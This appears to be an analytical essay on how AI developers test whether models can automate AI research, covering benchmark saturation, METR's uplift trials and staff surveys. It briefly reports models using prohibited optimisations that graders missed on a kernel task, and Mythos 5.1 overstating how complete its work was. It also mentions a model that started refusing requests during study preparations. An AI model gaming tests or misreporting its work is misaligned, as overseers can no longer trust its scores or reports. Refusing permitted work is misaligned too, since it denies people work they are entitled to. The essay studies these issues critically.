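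In May, Opus 4 passed the quadruped task in a single run but fell short on nearly all the others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model was the first to pass the hard kernel task and the language-model training task, and that it only just met the mark for hard forecasting. Two months later, Opus 4.5 passed the text-based task and the compiler's basic tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 describes the first suite as saturated or close to it, and no longer useful for showing that a model is below the threshold. Opus 4.5 still did not pass the compiler's complex tests, the only ones with a mark equivalent to a full week of expert work.

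These scores are noisier than they look in a table. Opus 4.5 missed the hard forecasting threshold that the older Sonnet 4.5 had met. The Sonnet 4.5 card also lists Opus 4's best quadruped score as 0.769, while the May card lists it as 1.25, so whether Opus 4 ever passed that task depends on which card one reads. The thresholds also moved a little. Anthropic counted Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 as having met the easy forecasting threshold, though neither reached the 5.8 it gave as the threshold in November.

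Opus 4.5 passed most of the tests for the entry-level researcher threshold but failed the test for the checkpoint, which was supposed to come well before it. The checkpoint is the ability to do software tasks of two to eight hours. Anthropic tested for it with 45 real bug reports from Python projects, each of which would take an engineer more than an hour, and set the passing mark at half. Opus 4.5 solved 21, or 47%.

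Part of the explanation is probably in the counting. The bug-fixing score is an average over ten attempts, while most scores in the first suite are the best of many. By the time of Opus 4.6, Anthropic was running every test 30 times. If a model has only a 10% chance of passing on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 30 attempts passes is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

Using a model's best run is the cautious choice when the aim is to rule out an ability, because a model that fails 30 times in a row very likely lacks it. But the best run is a poor guide to how the model would perform in everyday work, where nobody picks the best of 30 attempts.

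### The second suite and the end of easy rule-outs

Anthropic's second suite was closer to researchers' actual work. It used training materials for alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) and scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had done. The overall score was an average that gave more weight to the better tasks and to those that covered crucial research skills. Anthropic set the threshold at 0.6. It was confident that a model scoring below this could not work as an entry-level researcher, while a higher score would call for closer scrutiny.

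Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, had scored 0.440. Opus 4 scored only 0.355, although it was stronger in most respects. Anthropic suspected that this was partly because it had tuned the prompts and settings for Sonnet 3.7. The result didn't affect the May determination, since all these scores were far below the threshold, but it showed how much the suite could understate the ability of a model it hadn't been tuned for.

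Anthropic's determination for Sonnet 4.5 still rested partly on tests. The company no longer counted a few tasks in the first suite as evidence, but the model scored 0.514 on the second suite, below the cutoff, and the researchers Anthropic asked agreed that it could not replace a junior colleague. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on the second suite. Under Anthropic's own rule, a score 0.005 lower would have ruled out the model having reached the threshold, but such a small difference is not meaningful evidence of whether a model can do a job.

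Anthropic still concluded, based on its staff's judgement, that Opus 4.5 had not crossed the threshold. It expected that the model, given the same information and access as a remote engineer, would fail to investigate problems and work with colleagues the way a junior researcher does, and would lose coherence over several weeks. Anthropic also promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Such a report was one of the main requirements for a model that crossed the threshold, so Anthropic could comply with its policy without deciding whether borderline models had crossed it.

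Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the model had saturated most of the tests, and that the company ruled out the threshold mainly on the basis of a survey of 16 employees. On the kernel task, the model reached a 427-fold speedup with a new scaffold, well past the 300-fold mark that represents 40 hours of expert work. This was more than double its result with Anthropic's standard scaffold, which the company took as a sign that its tools, rather than the model, might be holding the scores down. Anthropic called its case for ruling out the threshold more tenuous than any before, and thought it highly probable that models in the near future could cross it.

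### OpenAI's tests for self-improvement

OpenAI also built tests from its own engineers' work. In one, an agent gets a copy of an OpenAI code repository as it stood before an employee changed it, along with a description of what the change should do. The agent edits the files and succeeds only if the result passes all of a set of hidden tests. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 44% of the changes.

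OpenAI still placed o3 below its High level, for much the same reason that Anthropic later gave for Opus 4.5. The model could competently carry out well-specified coding tasks, but these are much simpler than the work of a good research assistant, and o3 did poorly on more open-ended tasks.

A harder test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, consists of 20 problems that each delayed a major project at OpenAI by at least a day, such as an unexplained loss of performance or a subtle bug in training code. The agent gets the code and the records of the affected runs and has to find the cause. GPT-5 solved almost none of the problems in August 2025, and OpenAI found that it too was below High. The result was reasonable evidence for that finding because debugging is a large part of a research engineer's job. But the standard for High is a mid-career engineer working alone, who might also fail many problems that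 took a team at OpenAI at least a day.

### Why failing a test shows more than passing it

Both companies treated a low score as much better evidence than a high one. The reasoning behind a rule-out goes like this:

1. A model that could do an entry-level researcher's job would reach the pass mark.
2. This model had a fair chance to show what it can do, and did not reach the mark.
3. Therefore this model cannot do the job.

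The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first premise is plausible for Anthropic's second suite, since a junior researcher who could not do most of those small projects would not keep the job for long. It is more doubtful for the first suite, because plenty of good junior researchers have never written a compiler or trained a simulated robot, and some would presumably fail the 40-hour compiler tests. One such failure is therefore weak evidence that a model could not do the job. Opus 4 fell short on almost everything, which is much stronger evidence.

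The second premise depends on the people running the test. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 showed less than half of the kernel speedup it could achieve, and prompts tuned for another model may have lowered Opus 4's score on the second suite. Neither case changed a determination. But a company that relies on a model's narrow failure is also assuming it has found nearly the best way to use the model, and it has little time to search in the weeks before a release.

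To rule the threshold in, the argument would have to run the other way:

1. This model reached the pass marks.
2. A model that reaches the pass marks can also do the rest of the job.
3. Therefore this model can do the job.

Some passes came from breaking the task's rules. The kernel task used to have two more variants that prohibited certain optimisations. Anthropic's scaffold repeatedly asked the model whether it could do more, and Anthropic found that this often led the model to use the prohibited optimisations, which the grading program did not reject. The scores therefore reflected both skill and willingness to break rules, and Anthropic stopped treating those variants as reliable. It found Opus 4.6 doing this in two subtasks.

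But the argument fails mainly at its second premise. Most of the marks represent four to eight hours of expert work, but the job lasts months. Like the public suites, these tests give the model its goal. Employees who tried Opus 4.5 on their own work said that it excelled at tasks of this kind but lacked a person's grasp of the wider goal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the same gap in later models, which can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remain far behind at choosing what to aim for.

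Automatic scoring adds to the problem, because a model can try something, check its score and try again. METR's results on Claude Mythos 5.1, quoted in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, suggest how much this helps. METR tested the model on training a small language model as quickly as possible on a limited budget, on doing open-ended research and writing a report, and on judging conceptual arguments. Mythos 5.1 was markedly better than earlier Claude models at the speed test, but it was still below expert level on the other two, which require the most judgement.

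A pass is some evidence that a model can do the job, but the evidence is weaker when more models that cannot do the job also pass. Suppose that 95% of capable models would pass a certain test, against 10% of incapable ones. A pass is then 9.5 times as likely from a capable model as from an incapable one. If models improve at such tests until 80% of the incapable ones pass too, a pass is only 1.2 times as likely from a capable model, and a company that had put the chance of capability at 10% should raise it to about 12%. A fail would still be four times as likely from an incapable model, but few models would fail. Anthropic was in roughly this position in November 2025, when it had a model that passed most of the tests but, as far as its staff could tell, could not do the job.

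Anthropic set a mark and then found reasons to discount it once a model had passed, which critics might call moving the goalposts. That is only partly fair, because the Opus 4 card had said six months earlier that a score above 0.6 would lead to closer scrutiny. But the card didn't specify what that scrutiny would have to find, so Anthropic relied on the judgement of its staff, and no test would have corrected them if they were wrong about Opus 4.5.

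### Whether harder tests would solve the problem

If the tests became too easy, a company could make harder ones, which would help rule out that a model had reached the threshold. The compiler's complex tests still did this in November 2025, insofar as a junior researcher could be expected to pass them. A new suite with pass marks equivalent to 40 or 80 hours of expert work might have worked for a few more releases.

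It might not have stayed useful for long. Scores on the second suite rose from 0.355 to 0.604 in six months. On the language-model training task, where the mark was a fourfold speedup, Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A developer has to write each new test, check its grader and pay experts for a baseline before models saturate it.

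Making the tasks harder would also be the wrong fix. A kernel task with a mark of 500 would test whether a model is superb at kernels, which is not in much doubt, but not whether it notices that the kernel isn't worth optimising. To test that, a developer needs tasks that are long and vague and involve other people. Experts have to grade the results, as METR's staff did with its open-ended tasks, so the test becomes an organised way of collecting expert opinion. In 2025, Anthropic expected that models would soon solve every short, well-defined task that human experts can. It thought it might build longer tasks and might also have to rely more on expert judgement. It also suspected that a representative suite could cost more and work less well than measuring what AI did for research inside the company.

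Training makes this worse, because developers want models that are good at research engineering and so have good reason to train them on tasks that resemble the tests. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised Mythos 5.1 for tasks like the speed test on which it did so well. Even if a company does this without intending to cheat, the score will overstate how well the model does on work that nobody has turned into a training task.

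With harder test suites, developers can therefore keep showing for longer that models are below the threshold, but at increasing cost. Passing a suite would show that a model has reached the threshold only if the tests resembled the job so closely that passing them was the same as doing it. The most promising way to make tests more like the job is to use problems that a company's staff have had to solve, as Anthropic did in 2026.

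### What replaced the saturated tests

For a while, the old tests remained useful for comparing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-sized model released in June, concludes that the model did not reach the threshold because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This works well for smaller models, as long as the company has another way to rule out the threshold for its biggest one. By September, Anthropic had stopped running the old tests on its strongest model. It relied mainly on its experience using Mythos 5.1 in daily research, where the model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was and kept trying things that were not working.

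Anthropic also had a new test, CoBench, which it introduced in its August 2026 risk report. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, calls it a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers and gives three scores from the report:

| Model | CoBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2, which Anthropic does not plan to release | 62.8% |
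| Anthropic's minimum for a full substitute | 85% |

CoBench measures how well a model diagnoses faults, so Model 2's figure of 62.8% does not mean that it could stand in for a researcher 62.8% of the time. According to Anthropic, each problem is an issue that its engineers once had and solved. The model gets the company's systems as they were at the time, including code, logs, internal documents and employees' messages to each other, and has to work out what caused the issue. The cause that the engineers eventually found does not appear anywhere in this material. Another model uses a rubric to compare the answer with that cause.

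For example, a training run might have slowed down after somebody changed how it loads data. The model would have logs showing the slowdown, hundreds of recent code changes and perhaps a discussion in which two engineers blame the network. It would get credit for tracing the slowdown to the data-loading change.

CoBench fixes one fault of the earlier suites, because its material is as messy as in real work and most of it is irrelevant. It also has a kind of human baseline, since people solved every problem in it, though they may have needed several colleagues and a lot of time. But somebody has already noticed each issue and judged it worth investigating, and the model does not have to fix anything afterwards, choose an experiment or drop a project. The set also excludes issues that nobody managed to explain, and if the engineers settled on the wrong cause, a model that finds the right one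 will lose marks.

The 85% mark is also a judgement. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff entirely would score at least that much, and possibly far more. CoBench can therefore only rule this ability out, as the second suite does with its mark of 0.6. The premise is sound enough, because AI systems that took over all the research would have to find the causes of their own faults. Model 2 is 22 points short, which is a comfortable margin for now, but it scored 8 points more than Mythos Preview, and three more gains of that size would take a model past the mark. Anthropic would then know that the model was excellent at diagnosing faults, but would again have to ask its staff about the model's other abilities.

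Small differences on CoBench should not carry much weight either. Mythos 5 scored below the earlier Mythos Preview. On a slightly larger set of problems, Mythos 5.1 scored a little lower than Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. One possible reason is that Mythos 5.1 tended to stop investigating sooner. Anthropic doubts that this changed its absolute score much, and a gap of more than 20 points is unlikely to come from such an effect. A future model that scored just under 85% would be much harder to judge, as Opus 4.5 was when it scored just over 0.6.

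## Controlled trials of how much AI speeds up technical work

Test suites and diagnostic tests such as CoBench measure what a model can do by itself. OpenAI's High threshold depends on uplift, which is how much more people get done with AI than without it. An uplift trial measures this by having people do technical work with and without AI, choosing at random when they may use it.

The organisers can randomly assign either tasks or people to work with or without AI. If they assign tasks, each person does some with AI and some without, so differences in speed between people matter less. If they assign people, each person works either with AI or without it for the whole trial. Without random assignment, people would use AI on the tasks where it helps most, and a comparison would partly measure how well they chose those tasks.

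These trials usually measure how long a task takes. Lines of code are easier to count, but AI can increase them without increasing useful work. METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in 2025. Ten developers in the trial took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, yet Kwa (2026), a METR researcher's personal analysis, estimates that they wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task.

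The simplest way to calculate a speed-up is to divide the average time without AI by the average time with it. If tasks take 100 minutes without AI and 80 with it, people work 1.25 times as fast with AI, which cuts the time by 20%. A 2-fold speed-up cuts the time by 50%.

METR's report on its trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, used a regression that allows for the difficulty of each task:

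log T = α + β × A + δ × log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, and A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. F is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI, made before the random assignment. ε is the remaining variation. The ratio of time with AI to time without it is e^β. Logarithms suit this calculation because AI is more likely to change times by a percentage than by a fixed number of minutes.

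By chance, the tasks on which METR allowed AI were slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes, compared with 106 minutes for the other tasks. Based on plain averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but adjusting for the forecasts reduces this to 19%.

### METR's 2025 trial

Between February and June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed bugs to fix and features to add that they wanted to work on anyway, and split any task that would take more than two hours into smaller ones. After they made their forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task.

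The developers did 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time. METR gave the developers basic training in Cursor and had them record their screens. It checked 54 recordings of tasks where AI wasn't allowed and found that developers had used it in three.

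Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists a 38% cut. If METR had only asked the developers how much AI had helped, it would have got the direction of the effect wrong. The staff surveys that AI companies have relied on could mislead in the same way.

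The recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think the developers' familiarity with their projects also contributed to the slowdown, because AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best. Someone who can fix a bug in five minutes, as one of METR's own maintainers did, gains little by explaining it to an AI model.

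There is little evidence that inexperience with Cursor explains the slowdown. Developers did not clearly improve over their first 50 hours with the tool. The only developer initially recorded as having more than 50 hours seemed to be faster with AI. A second developer then told METR that they had misreported their own experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. Including that developer reduced the estimated speed-up for experienced users from about 25% to about zero.

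The trial is good evidence that early-2025 tools did not come close to doubling these developers' speed on this kind of work, since even the favourable end of the interval is a 2% slowdown. It is weaker evidence about AI researchers, who often write short new programs for an experiment. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large speed-ups on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and they expected better models to help more. The developers had done most of the tasks by the end of March 2025, before Claude Opus 4 existed.

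### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can work through a whole task. It recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together did more than 800 tasks on 143 projects. It published the results in February (METR 2026). The last column of the table converts each change in time into a speed-up.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Speed-up |
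| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84-fold |
| Ten returning, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22-fold |
| 47 new, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04-fold |

METR believes that the developers had probably become faster with AI than they were in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster. Taken at face value, these results would rule out a 2-fold speed-up, because the most favourable figure in either of the newer intervals is a 38% cut in time, which is a 1.6-fold speed-up.

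Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which was a problem for the trial. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks so they wouldn't have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

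The missing tasks are probably the ones on which AI helps most. Developers in the first trial were wrong about the average effect of AI but fairly good at ranking their tasks by how much it would help. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 10% on seven of them and makes the other three five times as fast. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial will show a 1.11-fold speed-up. Over all ten tasks, AI reduces 20 hours of work to 13.8, a 1.45-fold speed-up.

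The size of this error has a limit, however. Even if AI did the withheld tasks instantly, the overall speed-up could not be greater than

1 / ((1 − w) × r)

where w is the share of the work that the developer withheld, in hours by hand, and r is the ratio of time with AI to time without it on the rest. With METR's central estimates, a true 2-fold speed-up would require the returning developers to have withheld at least 39% of their work, and the new ones 48%. METR thinks that the problem affected only a minority of tasks, so a doubling seems unlikely for the new developers who took part. For the returning ones it is harder to exclude, because at the favourable end of their interval 19% would be enough. Neither figure applies to the people who refused to join, who may well be the heaviest users of AI.

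The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted large savings. The withheld tasks would therefore have to be very different from even the most promising submitted ones to change the overall estimate much. The example of a task taking two hours with AI and 20 without suggests that some of them were. TFD also estimated a 25% speed-up for the developer who gained most, but the highest of several dozen noisy estimates is bound to be partly luck.

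### How many tasks a trial needs

A trial's precision depends on how much task times vary for reasons other than AI. METR's first trial gives a realistic figure for this variation. Its confidence interval implies that the natural logarithm of task time had a standard deviation of about 0.62, after adjusting for forecasts of how long each task would take. Since e^0.62 is about 1.9, a task would typically take between about half and nearly twice as long as expected.

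Suppose a company wants to know whether AI gives its researchers a 1.2-fold or a 2-fold speed-up. It wants an 80% chance of telling the two apart at the usual 5% significance level. The number of tasks it needs in each group is

n = 2 × s² × 2.8² / (ln 2 − ln 1.2)²

where s is the standard deviation and 2.8 is the sum of the standard values for 5% significance (1.96) and 80% power (0.84). With s = 0.62, the top is about 6.03 and the bottom is 0.511², or 0.261, so n is just over 23. The company needs 24 tasks with AI and 24 without. The table gives the total for this and two finer comparisons, and for tasks whose times vary more, as those of research projects probably do.

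| Speed-ups to tell apart | Total tasks, s = 0.62 | Total tasks, s = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2-fold and 2-fold | 48 | 122 |
| None and 1.2-fold | 364 | 944 |
| 1.8-fold and 2-fold | 1,086 | 2,826 |

A company could therefore find out quite cheaply whether its speedup was far from 2-fold. At two hours each, 48 tasks would take one person less than three weeks, although a sensible trial would spread them over many people. If the true speedup were close to 2-fold, finding out whether it was above or below would cost much more. At METR's original rate of pay, 1,086 two-hour tasks would cost about $330,000, which is still little for a company that trains frontier models. The calculation assumes that people submit all their tasks and finish them. METR's follow-up had more than 800 tasks but failed because people did not do this.

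### Trials inside AI companies

AI companies are better placed than METR to run such trials, since they already employ the researchers and have the newest models. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published a randomised trial of how much AI speeds up their own researchers' ordinary work. Their published studies cover either other people or other kinds of work.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial from the summer of 2024 in which Google randomly assigned 96 of its software engineers to work with or without AI. Everyone had the same task, adding a service for logging messages to ten files of unfamiliar code, and finished when the code passed all its tests. The AI group had three tools, which completed code as they typed, adapted pasted code, and turned written instructions into code. That group was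 about 21% faster, with a wide confidence interval. Because everyone did the same task, engineers could not hold back tasks they would hate to do without AI. But the participants were not AI researchers, and the tools were much more limited than the agents of 2026. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published anything similar about its own researchers.

Anthropic has run a randomised experiment on its researchers, but the task was robotics. In *Project Fetch* (2025), it split eight researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and gave one team access to Claude. Each team had a day to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. The organisers gave the team without Claude a hint after it struggled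 to connect to its robot.

The apparent 2-fold speed-up comes from comparing only two teams. Even if Claude had made no difference, the team that got it would have had an even chance of being faster. The task also favoured AI because everyone was working with unfamiliar equipment and unreliable instructions from the internet, whereas METR's developers were in the opposite situation. Anthropic acknowledges the small sample and describes the tasks as practically trivial.

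Anthropic's other trials had different purposes. One examined whether relying on AI keeps software developers from learning skills. A table in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists only one trial for the seven companies it covers, Anthropic's test of whether Claude helped people plan how to acquire biological weapons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, details how AI is changing the company's research. It relies on records of what agents and researchers did, which OpenAI calls preliminary, and describes no randomised comparison.

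### Why a precise result might not settle a threshold

If a company ran a large trial in which nobody withheld a task and found a 2-fold speed-up, that figure would still apply only to tasks that people had listed in advance, and AI changes which tasks they list. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes two quantities that are easy to confuse: how much slower last week's work would have been without AI, and how much faster everyone would have to work, with no AI at all, for the company to be equally well off.

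The two differ because people use AI for things they would never have done without it. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as a program that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Suppose such a program takes one hour to write with AI and would take 20 without it. If it is counted as part of last week's work, it is a 20-fold speed-up. But nobody would have spent 20 hours on it, so it was presumably worth less than 20 hours of ordinary work, and if the researcher chose sensibly, it was worth at least the hour it took. The true gain is between no speed-up and a 20-fold one. A trial like METR's uses tasks that people would do anyway, so it misses this kind of work, including any ambitious project that only became feasible with AI.

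Agents also make it hard to measure how long a task took. Suppose a developer runs three agents at once and finishes three tasks in 90 minutes, when each task would have taken an hour without AI. If the developer records 90 minutes for each task, the trial shows a slowdown of 50%, even though three hours of work took half that time. Some participants in METR's follow-up had trouble reporting their time for this reason, and OpenAI reports that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once.

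For OpenAI's threshold, the control group should ideally consist of people who work as they did in 2024, but such people are becoming rare. In *Project Fetch*, the Anthropic staff who had to work without Claude all said it felt strange, and some thought their coding skills had declined, though the coding agent Claude Code had come out only six months earlier. If people are out of practice, they will be slower without AI than they were in 2024, and the trial will overstate the uplift. METR's missing tasks distort the result in the opposite direction, so a company with both problems would not know whether its estimate was too high or too low.

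Keeping AI away from the control group is difficult too. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the think tank RAND, draws on interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies. One pointed out that anybody with an internet connection can get an AI model, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere. Colleagues also share code and methods, so people without AI may benefit from what others have done with it.

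Trials are also slow. METR published its first results in July 2025, two months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 by the time METR published the follow-up. Paskov and colleagues interviewed someone who had seen a model start refusing requests during preparations for a study, after an unannounced update.

A late trial result can still show that AI has reached a productivity threshold, but it is less useful for showing that AI remains below one. If AI gave researchers a 1.2-fold speed-up last winter, a better model may have taken them past 2-fold since. But if last winter's model already gave them a 2-fold speed-up, its successor presumably gives them at least that. A late result can't show that AI has reached a threshold based on pace, such as Anthropic's.

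### Whether better designs would help

Some of these problems come from METR's position as an outsider. It had to persuade volunteers to give up AI for half their tasks, at a third of the original pay. A company could make participation part of its employees' normal duties for a few weeks and have managers submit every task on a team's list. METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and a return to fixed tasks like Google's.

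A company could also withhold only its newest model, leaving the control group with the previous one. People would object much less, and they would not be out of practice with the older model. An interviewee in Paskov and colleagues noted that companies often introduce products in stages anyway, so choosing at random who goes first would take little extra effort. But the difference between the groups would be smaller and therefore harder to detect. If a new model makes people 1.25 times as fast as the previous one did, a trial needs 244 tasks to detect the difference, about as many as METR's first trial had.

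Such a trial also measures only one step, while OpenAI's threshold covers all the progress since 2024. OpenAI would have to multiply the speed-ups from each step, and the errors would accumulate. For example, five 1.15-fold steps make a 2-fold speed-up. If OpenAI measured each step as precisely as METR measured the effect in its first trial, the interval for the total would run from about 1.4-fold to 2.8-fold.

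A trial could also randomly assign whole teams, rather than single tasks, to work with or without AI. A team that has AI for everything can run agents in parallel and choose new kinds of work, and its members have no reason to keep particular tasks out of the trial. But tasks done by the same team are alike, so each provides less information. If each team does 80 tasks and a tenth of the variation in task times comes from differences between teams, the number of tasks needed rises by a factor of 1 + 79 × 0.1 = 8.9. Distinguishing a 1.2-fold speedup from a 2-fold one would take about six teams, which is feasible, but distinguishing 1.8-fold from 2-fold would take about 120. If teams choose their own work, comparing times also no longer makes sense, so somebody has to judge how much the work was worth.

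Other trial designs would match the wording of the thresholds more closely. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose comparing people alone, AI alone and people with AI on AI research tasks. If AI did as well alone as with people, that would be evidence about both automation and uplift. They consider this moderately feasible but expensive, and say companies may not want to publish the results, because showing that people still add a great deal could undermine the marketing of AI agents.

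The most direct trial for OpenAI's High level would give some researchers a good mid-career engineer as an assistant and give others the AI. OpenAI could then measure how much such an assistant helps instead of guessing. It would have to start the trial well in advance, though, because a newly hired engineer needs time to learn the company's code, and better models would probably come out in the meantime.

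## Surveys of laboratory staff

A company that cannot wait months for a trial can ask its researchers how a new model helps their work. Anthropic relied on test scores to assess Claude Opus 4. It relied partly on its researchers' opinions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and mainly on a staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic asked staff about each model's capability (whether it could do an entry-level researcher's job) and its effect on their productivity (how much more they got done with it). The table summarises the answers for three models. A productivity gain of 100% means staff believe they get twice as much done.

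| Model | Respondents | How Anthropic chose them | Could the model replace an entry-level researcher? | Self-reported productivity gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18 | Mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | Nobody said yes | Median 100%, mean 220% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | General research channels, infrastructure and maintenance staff | At first, 2 said already and 3 said likely within three months | Median 100%, mean 152% |
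| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | Not described | 1 said already, 4 saw a 50% chance within three months | About 300% (geometric mean, from a separate survey) |

### Opus 4.5 and the heaviest users

To assess Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited 18 members of its technical staff, mostly from the 30 employees who used Claude Code the most. Participants spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks and kept notes and transcripts. Anthropic then asked them whether the model could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher.

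Anthropic had decided in advance that it would rule out the threshold if fewer than half of the 18 participants said the model could do the whole job and the median estimate of the productivity boost was below 3-fold. This rule was lenient, since eight participants could have said yes without changing the outcome. None did, though two called the model a near-complete replacement, with caveats.

The productivity condition was a closer call than the median suggests. The median gain of 100% is a 2-fold boost, well below the limit, but the mean gain of 220% is a 3.2-fold boost, which is above it. Nine participants reported gains of at least 100% and the other nine reported less, so the top nine must have averaged more than 340%. If they were right, AI was already making some of Anthropic's heaviest users over four times as productive. Using the median is sensible if the highest answers are exaggerated,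 but if they are accurate, it hides how much these users gained.

Most participants would rather have lost access to Opus 4.5 than to Claude Code, so their estimates reflect the benefit of a good coding agent at least as much as the benefit of the new model.

### Opus 4.6 and the five changed answers

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic sought a more typical group of staff, because the heaviest users might have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. It accepted that people who use a model less also know less about it. Anthropic noted in its February 2026 *Risk Report* that some of the participants' experience was with earlier versions of the model.

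Anthropic also changed the question. It now asked whether Opus 4.6 had a more than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its scaffold and tools. Participants therefore had to forecast the results of engineering work not yet done. This time Anthropic set no pass mark. It expected only that a model at the threshold would get many positive answers, from staff in most or all areas of its research.

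Eleven people answered that a replacement was unlikely, three that it was likely and two that it was already possible. Several of the five who gave positive answers had also said things that seemed inconsistent with those answers. For instance, a respondent might say that the model could replace a junior researcher but probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 out of 16.

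Anthropic had good reason to query the inconsistent answers, since some respondents had probably misunderstood the question. But it contacted only people whose answers suggested that the model was close to the threshold. Some of the eleven may have made the opposite mistake, perhaps by comparing the model with an excellent junior colleague instead of an adequate one. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, correcting only one kind makes the model look weaker than the staff think it is.

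Respondents also disagreed more than the unanimous total suggests. Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic says that some of them thought Opus 4.6 might already be close to the threshold if it had a sufficiently powerful scaffold. That view is compatible with answering "unlikely within three months", but it is much less reassuring. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*) responded "Yikes" to Anthropic's reliance on a survey of its own employees.

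### METR's review

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR reports that nothing was redacted.

METR's most damaging objection is that the lowest probability anyone could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance near zero had to choose the same answer as someone who put it just under 50%. The three hypothetical groups below show how little we can infer from the answers about the average opinion.

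| What the 16 people think | Average probability | Result that Anthropic would report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All say 1% | 1% | 0 out of 16 |
| Twelve say 5%, four say 45% | 15% | 0 out of 16 |
| All say 45% | 45% | 0 out of 16 |

The average of 16 answers of "below 50%" must be below 50%, but it is not necessarily low. The probabilities also cannot be multiplied together to get a tiny number, because the 16 people were all judging the same model and could all be wrong for the same reason.

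The original answers contained more information. Suppose that the three people who said "likely" meant 50% and the two who said "already possible" meant 100%. Even if the other eleven had all meant 0%, the average would have been

(3 × 50% + 2 × 100%) / 16 ≈ 22%

After the follow-up, the lowest possible average was 0%. Anthropic's policy when it released Opus 4.6 called for a positive case that the model was far enough below the threshold. The survey could not distinguish an average of 1%, which would have supported such a case, from one of 45%, which would have undermined it.

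Only 15 people answered "below 50%". One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question, and counted the missing answer as negative. METR considered this a significant error in how Anthropic presented the evidence. If that person was certain that the model could become a replacement, the average of all 16 answers could be slightly above 50%.

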